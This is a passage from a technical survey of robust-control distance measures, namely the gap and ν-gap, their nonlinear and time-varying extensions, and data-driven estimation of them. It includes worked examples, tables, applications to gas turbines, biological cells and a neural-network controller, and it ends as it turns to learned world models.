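The set D comes from uncertain parameters. Robust control engineers more often describe a model's error as an unknown system Δ at a particular place in the loop, for example added to the model's output. In *Distance Measures, Robust Stability Conditions and Robust Performance Guarantees for Uncertain Feedback*, Papageorgiou and Lanzon showed that each such description, or uncertainty structure, has its own distance and stability margin.

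The distance is the smallest peak gain among all Δ that turn the model into the plant. The margin is 1 divided by the peak gain of the closed-loop transfer function from the output of Δ to its input. If the distance is below the margin, the loop around the plant is stable exactly when a winding-number condition holds. As with the ν-gap, Δ may be unstable.

If the error Δ is added to the model P, the plant is P + Δ, so the distance is the peak of the difference between plant and model, and the margin is 1/‖C/(1+PC)‖. If Δ acts in a feedback path around the model, the plant is P/(1+ΔP). Then Δ is the difference between the reciprocals of plant and model, and the margin is 1/‖P/(1+PC)‖. The four-block structure allows errors at both the input and the output. Many different Δ give the same plant, and the smallest has a peak gain equal to the largest chordal distance between plant and model. For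 this structure, the winding-number condition is Vinnicombe's, so the distance is the ν-gap.

For P1 = 100/(2s+1), P2 = 100/(2s−1) and P3 = 100/(s+1)², with P1 as the model and C = 1, the results are:

| Form of the error | Distance to P2 | Distance to P3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added, P + Δ | 200 | 22.7 | 1 |
| Relative, P(1 + Δ) | 2 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Feedback, P/(1 + ΔP) | 0.02 | infinite | 1.01 |
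| Four-block (ν-gap) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

An added error covers neither P2 nor P3. The feedback structure covers P2 easily, because the reciprocals of P1 and P2 differ by only 0.02 at every frequency. A relative error narrowly covers P3. An engineer who knows how the plants differ can therefore choose a suitable structure.

Flight controllers for civil aircraft typically change their gains with the flight condition, but not with the aircraft's weight or centre of gravity, so one controller must work on several models at each flight condition. With this problem in mind, Papageorgiou and Lanzon suggest choosing the nominal model, the structure and the weighting functions that give the smallest family containing all the models. They presume that a smaller family is easier to control.

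### Many controllers or one good one

Gevers questions a similar assumption behind the worst-case ν-gap. A small δWC guarantees that many controllers stabilise every plant in D, but a satisfactory one among them may be no easier to find. In the simulation with the closed-loop data, a gain of 0.02 passes the single-number test, but the plant's output then settles at only a third of a constant reference.

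He gives a rival definition, in which a set D is control-oriented if a controller C designed from the model and D stabilises every plant in D, and its worst margin and worst performance over D are close to those on the model. This definition takes performance into account, but whether a set qualifies depends on the controller. The same set may be good for a cautious design but bad for an ambitious one, and the engineer does not know before the experiment which design will follow.

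Douma, Van den Hof and Bosgra, in *Controller Tuning Freedom Under Plant Identification Uncertainty*, made a case for distances that depend on the controller. They considered an engineer who wants to retune a controller that already works. Write the model as N/M and the present controller as U/V, with normalised coprime factors. The plants that this controller stabilises are

(N + VΔ)/(M − UΔ), with Δ stable,

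and the controllers that stabilise the model are

(U + MΓ)/(V − NΓ), with Γ stable.

When both the plant and the controller change, the new loop's stability depends on whether (VM + UN)(1 + ΓΔ) has a stable inverse. The first factor comes from the present loop and already has one, so the new loop is stable whenever the product of the norms of Γ and Δ is below 1. With the gap and the ν-gap, both can also change, but the sum of the two distances must be below the present margin.

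Douma and colleagues proved that the product rule permits at least as much retuning as either sum rule. In their example, the plant changes by 0.917 and the controller by 0.286, both measured in the gap. The margin is 0.057, so the gap cannot guarantee stability for either change alone. The norms of Δ and Γ are 0.968 and 0.764, and their product is about 0.74, which is below 1, so the new loop is stable.

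The two results differ partly in convenience. Vinnicombe's exact theorem also identifies every controller that stabilises all plants within a given ν-gap of the model, but it does not describe them as a region around the present controller, which someone retuning a loop needs. The product rule requires a present controller, and the distance between two plants changes when that controller does. The rule is therefore better suited to a factory loop that is already running than to planning a first experiment. In 2005 Gevers still saw no consensus on what makes an uncertainty set control-oriented.

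## Gap distances for nonlinear and time-varying systems

All the distances so far assume a linear plant, but valves open only so far and amplifiers deliver only so much voltage. For example, an amplifier that saturates at 1 volt has output sat(u), which equals the input u between −1 and 1 volt and stays at −1 or 1 beyond those limits. The pair (1, 1) is in the amplifier's graph, but its double (2, 2) is not, because an input of 2 gives an output of 1. The graph is therefore not a subspace.

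The amplifier also has no frequency response. It flattens the peaks of a sine wave of amplitude 2, which adds other frequencies to the output, so no single complex number describes the amplifier at the input's frequency. Without a frequency response, the chordal distance is undefined, and so is the winding number, because there is no curve whose turns around the origin can be counted.

### A map from one graph to the other

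A nonlinear plant still has a graph, and feedback splits signals between the graphs of the plant and the controller. Doyle, Georgiou and Smith (1993) showed in *The parallel projection operators of a nonlinear feedback system* that a nonlinear loop is stable exactly when a pair of nonlinear projections can split signals this way. Georgiou (1993) proposed a distance for plants that have a linear approximation along every trajectory in *Differential stability and robust control of nonlinear systems*. Georgiou and Smith (1996) compared the trajectories directly in *Robustness analysis of nonlinear feedback systems*, and published the full theory in 1997.

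Xie and French (2005), in *Nonlinear Output Feedback Control for Robust Stability*, give a short statement of it. Let Φ be a map that takes each pair in the graph of P to a pair in the graph of P′. It must be one-to-one and onto, send zero to zero, and be causal, which means that its result up to any time depends only on the original pair up to that time. The directed gap measures how far the best such map departs from the identity:

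δ(P, P′) = inf over Φ of sup over x ≠ 0 of ‖Φx − x‖ / ‖x‖.

The gap is again the larger of the two directed gaps. For linear plants, it equals the older gap whenever the older gap is below 1.

As before, T takes the outside signals (u0, y0) to the plant's input and output (u, y). Its gain ‖T‖ is now the largest ratio of the size of (u, y) to that of (u0, y0). If C stabilises P and

δ(P, P′) < 1/‖T‖,

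then C also stabilises P′. The new loop's gain is at most ‖T‖(1+δ)/(1−δ‖T‖).

The argument resembles the linear one:

1. For outside signals w, look for an x that satisfies w = x + (Φ − I)Tx, where I is the identity.
2. The loop around P splits x into Tx, which lies in P's graph, and x − Tx, which lies in the controller's graph. Hence w = ΦTx + (x − Tx). Since ΦTx lies in the graph of P′, this is how the loop around P′ splits w.
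3. The operator (Φ − I)T has gain at most δ‖T‖, which is below 1. So x is at most 1/(1−δ‖T‖) times as large as w, and the bound on the new loop follows.

The inequality alone does not ensure that x exists. Georgiou and Smith assume that the loop around P′ has a solution for all time. French and Bian, in *A biased approach to nonlinear robust stability and performance*, assume only that the loop is causal and has at most one solution, but they restrict Φ further.

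### A plant with a limited input

Let P be the unstable plant dy/dt = y + u, and let P′ be the same plant with a saturating input, dy/dt = y + sat(u). Saturation depends on a signal's peak, which can be high even when the signal has very little energy, so the size of a pair (u, y) here is the largest value that |u| or |y| reaches.

Once y exceeds 1 in P′, no input can bring it back, because the input can lower dy/dt by at most 1 while y itself raises it by more than 1. A disturbance can push y that far, so no controller stabilises P′ against all disturbances. The same holds for every linear plant with exponentially unstable dynamics and a bounded input, a result from the 1980s that *Nonquadratic global asymptotic stability certificates for saturated linear feedbacks* (2026) restates.

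P can hold y at 10 with an input of −10, but in a bounded pair of P′, y never exceeds 1. Any map between the graphs must therefore move P's pair by at least 9, or 0.9 of its size. For pairs of size up to R, the gap is at least 1 − 1/R, which approaches 1 as R grows, so the global gap is at least 1. No controller has a margin above 1, because T leaves pairs in the plant's graph unchanged and so has a gain of at least 1. The global gap between P and P′ is therefore too large to guarantee stability for any controller.

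Yet the two plants are identical while |u| stays at or below 1. With a controller gain of 2, the loop around P obeys

dy/dt = −y + u0 + 2y0.

If neither outside signal exceeds r, then |y| is at most 3r and |u| is at most 9r. For r up to 1/9, the input never reaches its limit, so the loops around P and P′ behave identically. In the theorem's terms, T has a gain of 9, and the gap restricted to pairs of size up to 1 is zero.

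Georgiou and Smith therefore added a local theory, which compares graphs only over bounded sets of signals. Its guarantee is still conservative, since the loop around P′ tolerates outside signals up to 1/3, three times the guaranteed size. A larger constant disturbance can push y past 1.

The local theory also covers plants whose output can become infinite in finite time. In the plant dy/dt = −y + y² + u, for example, an output of 2 grows to infinity in 0.69 seconds with zero input. Small disturbances never bring the output near values that grow this way. Hilborne and Lanzon (2022) later proved another local stability theorem and derived a local small-gain condition from it.

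### When the loop has no finite gain

Restricting the signals does not help if small signals cause the problem. French and Bian give an example from adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts itself while it runs. The plant is dy/dt = θy + u, with θ positive and unknown. The controller multiplies the error y0 − y by a gain k, which starts at zero and grows at the rate α(y0 − y)².

Suppose θ and α are both 1. Once a disturbance moves y away from zero, y keeps growing at least until k reaches 1, which requires the energy of the error to reach 1. If size means the square root of energy, a disturbance of size 0.001 leads to signals of size at least 1, a ratio of at least 1,000. Smaller disturbances give larger ratios, so ‖T‖ is infinite and the theorem gives a margin of zero. But the loop's response to any finite-energy disturbance has finite energy, and the loop does tolerate small changes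 in the plant.

French and Bian solve this by allowing a bias β in the definition of stability:

‖Tw‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ + β.

If γ is the same for all disturbances, the controller stabilises every plant whose directed gap from the model is below 1/γ. In the adaptive loop γ grows with the disturbance, so the guaranteed margin depends on how large the disturbances may be. A larger α reduces the bias, because k reaches a stabilising value sooner, but k then overshoots and γ rises. The linear controller with the smallest ‖T‖ has the largest margin, but French and Bian show that minimising ‖T‖ and maximising the margin are different design problems for nonlinear loops.

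Bian, in *Generalized Gap Metrics and Robust Stability of Nonlinear Systems*, allows a bias in the gap as well, so two plants have a gap of zero if their paired signals never differ by more than a fixed amount. For example, an amplifier of gain 1 that ignores the first 0.1 volts of its input has a gap of zero from an ideal amplifier, because their outputs never differ by more than 0.1 volts. If the loop around the ideal amplifier has a gain of 9 and no bias, the loop around the other amplifier also has a gain of at most 9, with a bias of at most 1 volt. This guarantee could be too weak for precise work, because the signals of interest may be far smaller than 1 volt.

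The nonlinear gap is also hard to compute. Zahedzadeh, Marquez and Chen (2008), in *On the Computation of an Upper Bound on the Gap Metric*, report that no generally applicable method exists and that the literature contains only a few worked examples. Their example compares a circuit with a 10-ohm resistor and a nonlinear inductance to the same circuit with a delay of h seconds. They construct a map by hand to show that the directed gap is between 0.1(1 − e^(−10h)) and 2.2h. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, it is between 0.06 and 0.22. A feedback gain of 1 has a margin of 0.46 on the circuit without the delay, so it is safe for delays up to about 0.2 seconds. Their more general method adds the gains of the two plants. This gives an upper bound of 1.28 for every delay, and a bound above 1 cannot show that any controller is safe.

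### What replaces the winding number

The ν-gap needs more than a map between graphs, because its formula relies on the winding-number condition to exclude pairs such as 1/(s+1) and 1/(s+1) + ε/(s−1). Anderson and De Bruyne (1999), in *On a nonlinear generalization of the ν-gap metric*, restated the margin and the ν-gap in terms of input and output signals and used this to derive a stability theorem for nonlinear plants.

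Anderson, Brinsmead and De Bruyne (2002), in *The Vinnicombe metric for nonlinear operators*, extended the ν-gap to nonlinear operators using time-varying linear ones. A nonlinear plant behaves like a time-varying linear plant near any one trajectory. For example, if dy/dt = −y³ + u, a small deviation e from the trajectory y(t) obeys de/dt = −3y(t)²e plus the change in the input. For time-varying linear plants, Anderson and colleagues defined counterparts of unstable poles, normalised coprime factors and the winding number. The resulting distance guarantees stability and performance, and it equals the ν-gap if the plants do not change with time. For nonlinear operators they obtained a pseudometric, which can be zero between two different systems.

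Another way to replace the winding number is to require a continuous path between the two plants on which no plant reaches chordal distance 1 from the starting point. This is motivated by the fact that, as one plant changes gradually into another, a loop can lose stability only by crossing the stability boundary. The idea of a path does not depend on linearity. Brinsmead and Anderson (2002), in *Properties of the Graph Topology for Scalar Transfer Functions*, studied when such paths exist for linear plants, as a step towards the nonlinear case.

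The plants 0.1/(s−1) and −0.1/(s−1) show why paths are the stricter test when there is one input and one output. The plants pass the winding-number test and have a ν-gap of 0.198. But if the gain changes gradually from 0.1 to −0.1, it passes through zero, where the unstable pole disappears and the ν-gap from the starting plant jumps to 1. Every other path between them through single-input, single-output plants also has such a jump. Adding an unused second input makes a path without a jump possible, because the gain can then rotate from (0.1, 0) through (0, 0.1) to (−0.1, 0) without reaching zero.

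Vinnicombe (1999), in *A ν-gap distance for uncertain and nonlinear systems*, wanted to replace a complicated set of nonlinear plants with a simpler set of linear ones. This required a distance between sets that bounds any controller's worst performance over one set by its worst performance over the other. Vinnicombe found two such distances that equal the ν-gap when each set contains a single linear plant. One uses a nonlinear ν-gap between whole systems, so it applies to nonlinear plants. The other computes a distance at each frequency and takes the largest, so it applies only to linear time-invariant plants. For sets of such plants, the frequency-by-frequency distance is the smaller of the two. Vinnicombe concluded that no general distance between sets appears to reduce to the least conservative one in the linear case.

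A likely reason is that a distance between whole systems must match each plant with a single plant in the other set. Suppose one set contains all constant gains from 1 to 2, and the other contains those gains plus a plant whose gain rises from 1 to 2 very slowly over many decades of frequency. Its phase shift is small, so at each frequency it nearly equals some constant gain. But every constant gain is at least 0.16 away from it at one end of the range or the other. For a nonlinear plant, the match cannot change from one frequency to the next.

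The nonlinear ν-gap is no easier to compute than the nonlinear gap. Griggs and colleagues noted in 2004 that nobody could calculate the nonlinear or time-varying versions analytically for general classes of systems.

### Time-varying plants and quadratic constraints

The graph of a time-varying linear plant is still a subspace, but it depends on when the signals start. Khong and Cantoni (2013), in *Time-varying generalisations of the gap and ν-gap metrics induce the same topology*, therefore compute the gap for every starting time and take the largest value. An amplifier whose gain is 2 for one second and 1 otherwise has a gap of 0.32 from an amplifier whose gain is always 1, the same as if its own gain were always 2.

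Their ν-gap uses the Fredholm index in place of the winding number. The index of an operator is the number of independent inputs that it sends to zero, minus the same number for its adjoint, the counterpart of a matrix's transpose. If the index is nonzero for any starting time, the ν-gap is 1. Khong and Cantoni proved that the inequalities between the gap and the ν-gap for time-invariant systems also hold in this setting, so the two distances still define the same topology.

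Jönsson, Cantoni and Kao (2008), in *On Structured Robustness Analysis for Feedback Interconnections of Unstable Systems*, connect the ν-gap to integral quadratic constraints, a standard tool for analysing loops with nonlinear or uncertain parts. Such a constraint requires the integral of a quadratic expression in the signals to be positive, or negative, for every pair in a graph. For the ν-gap the expression is

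β²‖w‖² − d(w)²,

where d(w) is the distance from the pair w to the model's graph. If the ν-gap is at most β, this is never negative for pairs in the plant's graph. If the margin exceeds β, it is always negative for nonzero pairs in the controller's graph. The two graphs then share no nonzero pair, so the loop around the plant cannot be on the border of instability.

Jönsson and colleagues replace the winding-number test with the condition that small steps in the ν-gap connect all the plants in the uncertain set. A controller that stabilises one of these plants then stabilises them all, provided the constraints hold for every plant. If the uncertainty has several separate components, an engineer can write a constraint for each and combine them, which the ν-gap alone does not allow. Unlike the usual theory of these constraints, this version lets the components be unstable.

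### A neural network as the controller

A nonlinear controller causes the same difficulty as a nonlinear plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) examined a neural-network policy trained by reinforcement learning to control a process through a valve. The policy learned on the stable plant 3.8163/(156.46s+1) without delay and then stayed fixed. The tests, which Wafi carried over from a 2024 conference paper, added delays and also reversed the sign of the plant's pole to make the plant unstable. Some tests used a Smith predictor, which runs the model with and without the delay and uses the difference to correct the measured output.

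Wafi reports the ν-gap from the delay-free stable plant to each of the others. Some of these values can be checked with the chordal-distance formula:

| Delay (s) | Stable plant, reported | Stable plant, exact delay | Unstable plant, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.116 | 0.490 |
| 25 | 0.418 | 0.476 | 0.525 |
| 50 | 0.625 | 0.752 | 0.735 |
| 100 | 0.813 | 0.974 | 0.912 |
| 150 | 0.891 | 1 | 0.970 |

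The reported values for the stable plant match those from a common first-order approximation of the delay, which understates the distance when the delay is long. With the exact delay modeled, the ν-gap reaches 1 at a delay of about 133 seconds, which shifts the phase by 180 degrees at the frequency where the gain is 1. Wafi cautions that if the calculation used approximate delays, the values apply only to the approximate models.

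Without the predictor, the policy worked on the stable plant for delays below about 20 seconds and deteriorated beyond that. At a delay of 10 seconds, it did worse on the unstable plant than on the stable one. With the predictor, it tracked the target on the unstable plant about equally well at all the delays shown. These results are consistent with the order of the ν-gaps, but they come from finite-length simulations, which do not prove stability.

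The ν-gap theorem cannot supply the proof because it requires the controller's margin. The formula for that margin is for linear controllers and cannot be applied directly to a neural network. The conference paper gave a "benchmark robustness quantity" of 0.7917, which exceeds several of the distances in the table, but Wafi declines to treat it as the policy's margin.

An engineer could instead linearise the policy around an equilibrium and compute the resulting margin. This would certify only the linearised loop, and even that is doubtful here because the simulated valve sticks: it does not move until the command differs from its position by more than a threshold, so there is no feedback for very small signals.

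Bian's version of the gap handles the valve's sticking better. The valve's position always stays within the threshold of the command, so the gap due to sticking is zero, with a bias equal to the threshold. But a certificate would still require a bound on the gain of the loop formed by the policy and the model, and Wafi does not compute one. Wafi proves a separate stability test for a fixed policy whose output changes at a limited rate with its input, but that test does not cover the Smith predictor or unstable plants.

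## Estimating system distances from data, 2017 to 2026

To check whether a controller will work on the plant, an engineer needs only one distance to compare with the controller's stability margin. Since 2017, several groups have tried to estimate such distances directly from measurements, without first identifying the plant or a set of plausible plants.

Koenings, Krueger, Luo and Ding (2017) took this approach in *A data-driven computation method for the gap metric and the optimal stability margin*. An engineer needs both the gap and the optimal margin, because the gap theorem can cover a controller only if the gap is smaller than that margin.

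### Finding the ν-gap by repeated experiments

Guerrero and colleagues estimate the ν-gap with a version of power iteration, a standard method for finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. They repeat an experiment and each time move the input's energy towards the frequencies where plant and model differ most:

1. Apply the same random input, scaled to unit energy, to the plant and the model, and record both outputs.
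2. Compute the spectra U of the input, Y of the plant's output and Y0 of the model's output. The frequency responses are Y/U and Y0/U, so the chordal distance at each frequency is

   κ = |U| |Y − Y0| / √((|U|² + |Y|²)(|U|² + |Y0|²)).

3. Multiply the input's amplitude at each frequency by κ and give it the phase of Y − Y0. Convert the result back into a time signal. The square root of its energy is the current estimate of the ν-gap.
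4. Rescale this signal to unit energy and use it as the next input.

Suppose the input contains two frequencies with equal amplitudes and chordal distances of 0.2 and 0.1. Each round doubles the amplitude of the first relative to the second, and the estimates are 0.158, 0.184 and 0.196, approaching 0.2. Without noise, each estimate is a weighted average of the chordal distances, so it cannot exceed the largest one. An engineer who stops too early will therefore underestimate the distance, which is the unsafe direction of error.

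The winding-number condition needs information from all frequencies, but later inputs contain little except the peak frequency. Guerrero and colleagues therefore average the spectra from the first ten runs. They use these averages to compute f, the function in the winding-number test, and add up its phase changes from one frequency to the next. For two stable plants, f must not circle the origin. If it does or comes too close, the algorithm stops and returns a ν-gap of 1.

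They tested the method on simulated gas turbines, with fuel valve position as input and generated power as output. In the first test, the plant used published parameters for a 172-megawatt turbine, and the model used parameters fitted to data from a 162-megawatt turbine. With noise on both outputs, the average estimate over 100 simulations settled after about 60 iterations near 0.2172, the value MATLAB computes from the equations. Any controller with a margin above 0.2172 on the model would therefore stabilise the plant.

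The second test compared two turbine types, of about 294 and 88 megawatts, to see whether a valve controller tuned for the larger one would also suit the smaller. The average estimate of the ν-gap reached MATLAB's value of 0.3323 after about 100 iterations. The controller's stability margin on the larger turbine would have to exceed this value to guarantee stability on the smaller one, but loop shaping accepts designs with margins as low as 0.25. The operator in the example also hopes to avoid a full emissions test on the smaller turbine, but the ν-gap was computed only from valve position and power, so it gives no information about emissions.

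Each run has 9,000 samples at 0.05-second intervals and lasts seven and a half minutes, so a hundred runs take 12.5 hours on each turbine. A specialist's tuning visit usually takes one to three days, so the time saved is modest.

A third test checked the winding number. The first plant was (1 − z⁻¹)/(1 − 0.8z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is a delay of one sample, and the second was the same plant with 1.8 times the gain and one more sample of delay. At the highest frequency their responses are 1.11 and −2, which are 0.93 apart. The function f is 1 at zero frequency and −1.22 at the highest, and it circles the origin once. After ten runs, the algorithm detected the encirclement and rejected the pair.

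That rejection matters little in practice, since hardly any controller has a margin above 0.93. It matters much more for a pair such as

100/(s+1) and 100(s−0.001)/((s+1)(s+0.001)).

Both plants are stable and their chordal distance never exceeds 0.02, but they fail the winding-number test. Unit feedback stabilises the first but gives the second an unstable pole at about +0.001. After a unit step, the second plant's output rises towards 100 like the first's, then slowly falls and changes sign only after 690 seconds. A 450-second run ends before that, so the check would probably not reveal the problem.

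### What the estimate does not guarantee

This method estimates the ν-gap without an error bound, but the classical theorem uses the exact value. Guerrero and colleagues analyse the algorithm without noise and include noise only in the simulations. The worst-case ν-gap from prediction-error identification holds with a stated probability, provided the model equation has the right form.

The method also covers only linear plants with one input and one output. It applies the test signal directly to the plant, so the plant should be stable. The method could not compare P1 with the unstable P2 = 100/(2s−1), because P2's output would grow without limit during the test.

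The engineer must find the controller's margin separately, which is easy when one of the systems is a known model. If both are unknown, as with two turbines in a power station, Guerrero and colleagues suggest estimating the norm of T by power iteration as well. Without noise, that estimate also approaches the true norm from below. Since the margin is 1 divided by the norm, it will look too large while the ν-gap looks too small, and both errors make the controller seem more robust than it is.

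Guerrero, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas had used power iterations a year earlier, in *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025), to estimate a lower bound on the structured singular value. This value is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest error of a given form that can destabilise a loop, so a lower bound can likewise make the loop look more robust than it is.

Date and Cantoni estimated the chordal distance from noisy closed-loop data in 2004, though Guerrero and colleagues write that they know of no earlier data-driven method for the ν-gap. The newer method does not need the prior bounds on the noise and the loop's decay that Date and Cantoni used, but the engineer must be able to run many experiments on the plant.

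### Comparing recorded trajectories

A finite experiment shows only what a plant does over a finite time, so *Behavioral uncertainty quantification for data-driven control* (Padoan, Coulson and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance based on trajectories of finite length. All the input-output trajectories of length L that a linear system can produce, from any initial state, form a subspace. The system's graph is also a subspace, but this one has finite dimension, equal to mL + n for a system with m inputs and order n. The L-gap between two systems is the sine of the largest angle between their subspaces.

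A single recording is enough to find the subspace if the input is varied enough. The overlapping windows of length L in the recording then span all trajectories of that length, by the fundamental lemma of Willems and co-authors.

Take the plants y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t) and y(t+1) = 0.8y(t) + u(t), and apply the input 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 to both from rest:

| Plant | y(1) | y(2) | y(3) | y(4) | y(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
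| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.512 |

For L = 2, each window is a list of four numbers, u(t), u(t+1), y(t) and y(t+1). The first plant's windows are (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0.5), (0, 1, 0.5, 0.25) and (1, 0, 0.25, 1.125). The fourth equals the first plus a quarter of the second, so the windows span three dimensions, and all are perpendicular to (1, 0, 0.5, −1). The second plant's windows are all perpendicular to (1, 0, 0.8, −1). The angle between the two subspaces equals the angle between these vectors, which is 10 degrees, so the L-gap is 0.174. For longer windows, a computer finds the angle with a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation.

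For prediction, the L-gap means that for any two-sample trajectory of one plant, the other plant has a trajectory that differs from it by at most 17.4 percent of its size. But the L-gap cannot replace the ν-gap in the stability theorem. The controller gain −0.2 has a margin of 0.263 on the first plant, which equals the ν-gap between the plants and is well above the L-gap. Yet this gain turns the second plant into y(t+1) = y(t), which is on the border of instability. Padoan and colleagues proved that for stable plants, the limit of the L-gap as L grows is at most the classical gap. They did not prove that the two are equal, and a lower bound on the gap cannot guarantee stability.

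They used the L-gap to recognise when a plant has changed. Their simulated plant switches between two modes:

- y(t) = 0.2y(t−1) + 0.24y(t−2) + 2u(t−1)
- y(t) = 0.7y(t−1) − 0.12y(t−2) + u(t−1)

The controller used data-enabled predictive control, which plans inputs directly from recorded trajectories instead of from a fitted model. It started with trajectories from the wrong mode, and the output missed its target. Whenever the L-gap between the stored and the latest trajectories exceeded 0.3, the controller replaced the stored data. By about step 22 it was using data that matched the current mode, and tracking improved. It also adapted when the plant switched modes at step 40. A controller that kept its original data tracked poorly until step 40, when the plant switched to the mode that data came from.

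The noise in this simulation had a standard deviation of only 0.0001. Noise matters because it adds dimensions to the space the data span. In the small example above, any error in the fourth window would generally make the four windows span the whole four-dimensional space. One therefore has to decide how many dimensions come from the system rather than from noise, usually by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values.

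If two subspaces have different dimensions, the L-gap is 1 however similar they are otherwise. Padoan and Coulson (2025), in *Distances between finite-horizon linear behaviors*, proposed distances that avoid this. One of them is

√(difference in dimension + sum of sin²θ over all the angles θ).

In a test on a 0.2-hertz sine wave, with other sine waves added as faults, the L-gap rose to 1 for every fault. The new distance also showed how severe the fault was, measured by the number of added waves. By the formula, one added wave gives 1.41 and two give 2. Without noise, however, the amplitude of an added wave does not affect the new distance, so a barely visible fault counts as much as a large one. The new distances also have no stability guarantee.

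### Sharing controllers between similar systems

An engineer with many similar systems can use distances to decide which of them can share a controller. Munser, Hempel and colleagues did this in *Prototypical Description and Controller Design for a Set of Systems* (2020) for 80 stable and unstable systems with known equations. They computed the ν-gap between every pair and grouped the systems so that no two in a group were more than 0.6 apart, which produced five groups.

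For each group they constructed a prototype, a new system whose largest ν-gap to any member is as small as possible. If the prototype's optimal margin exceeds that distance, one controller stabilises the whole group. Using a new system instead of an existing member can considerably reduce the margin required. If two members are 0.6 apart and one of them serves as the prototype, the controller needs a margin above 0.6. A system halfway between them on the sphere is only 0.32 from each, so a margin above 0.32 is enough.

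*Data-Based Clustering and Control of Similar Biological Systems* (Zhang, Papachristodoulou and Kempf, 2026) replaces the equations with data. In its application, light controls how strongly bacteria produce a fluorescent protein. Genetically identical cells respond differently, and a laboratory chip can hold up to a million of them, so designing a controller for each would take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 cells whose production and decay rates varied by up to 20 percent in either direction, and recorded each cell's response.

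One grouping algorithm measures the distance between cells with a variant of the L-gap that includes only trajectories starting from rest. It picks group leaders that are far apart, assigns every other cell to a leader, and designs one controller per group from the leader's data. Two groups were enough to meet the method's theoretical condition, which reduced the number of controller designs from 100 to 2. The shared controllers performed only slightly worse than individual ones, and the loss was smaller with five groups.

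The theorem behind the grouping is much weaker than the classical one. It guarantees only that the shared controller's loop is well-posed over the chosen horizon of ten samples, meaning that every combination of outside signals leads to exactly one set of inputs and outputs. The loop can still be unstable. For example, the plant y(t+1) = 2y(t) + u(t) with a controller gain of zero is well-posed over any horizon, although its output doubles at every step.

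The theorem guarantees nothing new for these cells, because any controller that uses only present and past measurements gives a well-posed loop with any of them, however far apart the cells are. In their sampled model, an input affects the output only from the next sample onwards, so one can compute all the signals in the loop step by step.

Zhang and colleagues' bound on performance is more informative. Let b be the stability margin over the finite horizon. If the leader's loop has b = 0.7 and a follower is at distance 0.1 from the leader, their signals differ by at most 0.28 times the size of the outside signals. In the simulations, the differences in cost stayed well within the corresponding bound. But the bound applies only if the distance is below 1 − √(1−b²), which is 0.29 for b = 0.7 and 0.13 for b = 0.5. This limit is stricter than necessary because the proof adds the sines of angles.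 Adding the angles, as the classical theorem does, would raise the limit to b.

The simulations used linearised cells, noise-free data and exact measurements of every state. The method also computes a distance for every pair of cells, or 4,950 distances for 100 cells and about 500 billion for a million. The farthest-point algorithm needs only the distances to the leaders, so most of these calculations may be avoidable.

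### Plants with random parameters

A probability distribution can also describe cells that vary in this way. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* considers a plant with normally distributed parameters, so its gap from the nominal model is a random variable. The paper assumes that a change in the parameters moves the normalised coprime factors by at most λ times the size of the change. The same bound then holds for the gap, so a standard inequality for normal variables limits the probability that the gap is far above its mean.

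Let σ be the standard deviation of each parameter, m the mean gap and b the controller's margin on the nominal model. If m is below b, then

P(the controller stabilises the plant) ≥ 1 − exp(−(b − m)² / (2σ²λ²)).

Suppose an amplifier has a nominal gain of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the controller has a margin of 0.3. The mean gap is about 0.04 and λ is 1, so the controller works with a probability of at least 96.6 percent. The gap actually exceeds 0.3 in fewer than one in a million amplifiers. The bound is loose mostly because λ has to cover all gains and is set by those near zero. Near a gain of 1, the factors change only half as fast, and using λ = 0.5 would lower the bound on the failure probability to about one in a million.

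The mean gap is usually unknown as well, so the paper bounds it by the gap at the average parameters plus λσ√p, where p is the number of parameters. For the amplifier, this gives 0.1 instead of 0.04, and the guaranteed probability falls to 86 percent. With 25 such parameters, the bound on the mean would be 0.5, and the theorem would give no guarantee for a controller with a margin of 0.3.

Unlike the classical theorem, this result allows some plants to lie outside the guaranteed distance, as long as they are rare. But the engineer must know the distribution and λ, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those assumptions. The paper also excludes unstable plants, on the grounds that their gap from the nominal model is 1. This removes one of the gap's main advantages, which is that it can be small between a stable plant and an unstable one, as with the stable P1 and the unstable P2, whose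 gap is only 0.02.

In *Distance Between Stochastic Linear Systems*, Renganathan and Khong (2025) compare two distributions of plants instead of one distribution and one model. They use the Wasserstein distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least effort needed to turn one pile into the other. In one version, the effort of moving from one plant to another is the gap between them. The other version uses the chordal distance to compute a Wasserstein distance at each frequency, then takes the largest value over all frequencies. They proved that the frequency version is never larger than the gap version, just as the ν-gap is never larger than the gap.

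These distances average over the plants, so they don't fit directly into the classical theorem. Suppose all amplifiers of one type have a gain of 1, while half of another type have a gain of 1 and half a gain of 2. Matching the two types means moving half of the second type by 0.32, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.16. The controller gain −1/2 has a margin of 0.32 on the first type, twice this distance, but it fails on every amplifier with a gain of 2. Raising the distances moved to a power q before averaging, then taking the qth root, gives more weight to large moves. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.22 for q = 2 and approaches the worst case of 0.32 as q grows. Renganathan and Khong leave to future work the question of what such a distance guarantees about a controller.

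## Distances for learned world models based on value and decisions, 2017 to 2026

A world model predicts what will happen if a robot or software agent takes a given series of actions. It is usually a neural network trained on recorded experience. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can use a world model to compare candidate actions before it acts, train a policy on simulated experience, or estimate how well a finished policy will do. A policy is a rule that picks actions, so it corresponds to the controller, and the world model corresponds to the engineer's model of the plant.

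Developers commonly train the network to predict one step ahead by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded next states. A planner then feeds each prediction back into the model to predict many steps ahead, so small errors build up. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) instead trained models on longer stretches of trajectory, which improved long-range predictions in tests on 18 dynamical systems. But this loss still measures only how well the predictions match the data, not whether planning with the model leads to good actions.

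### Better predictions, worse plans

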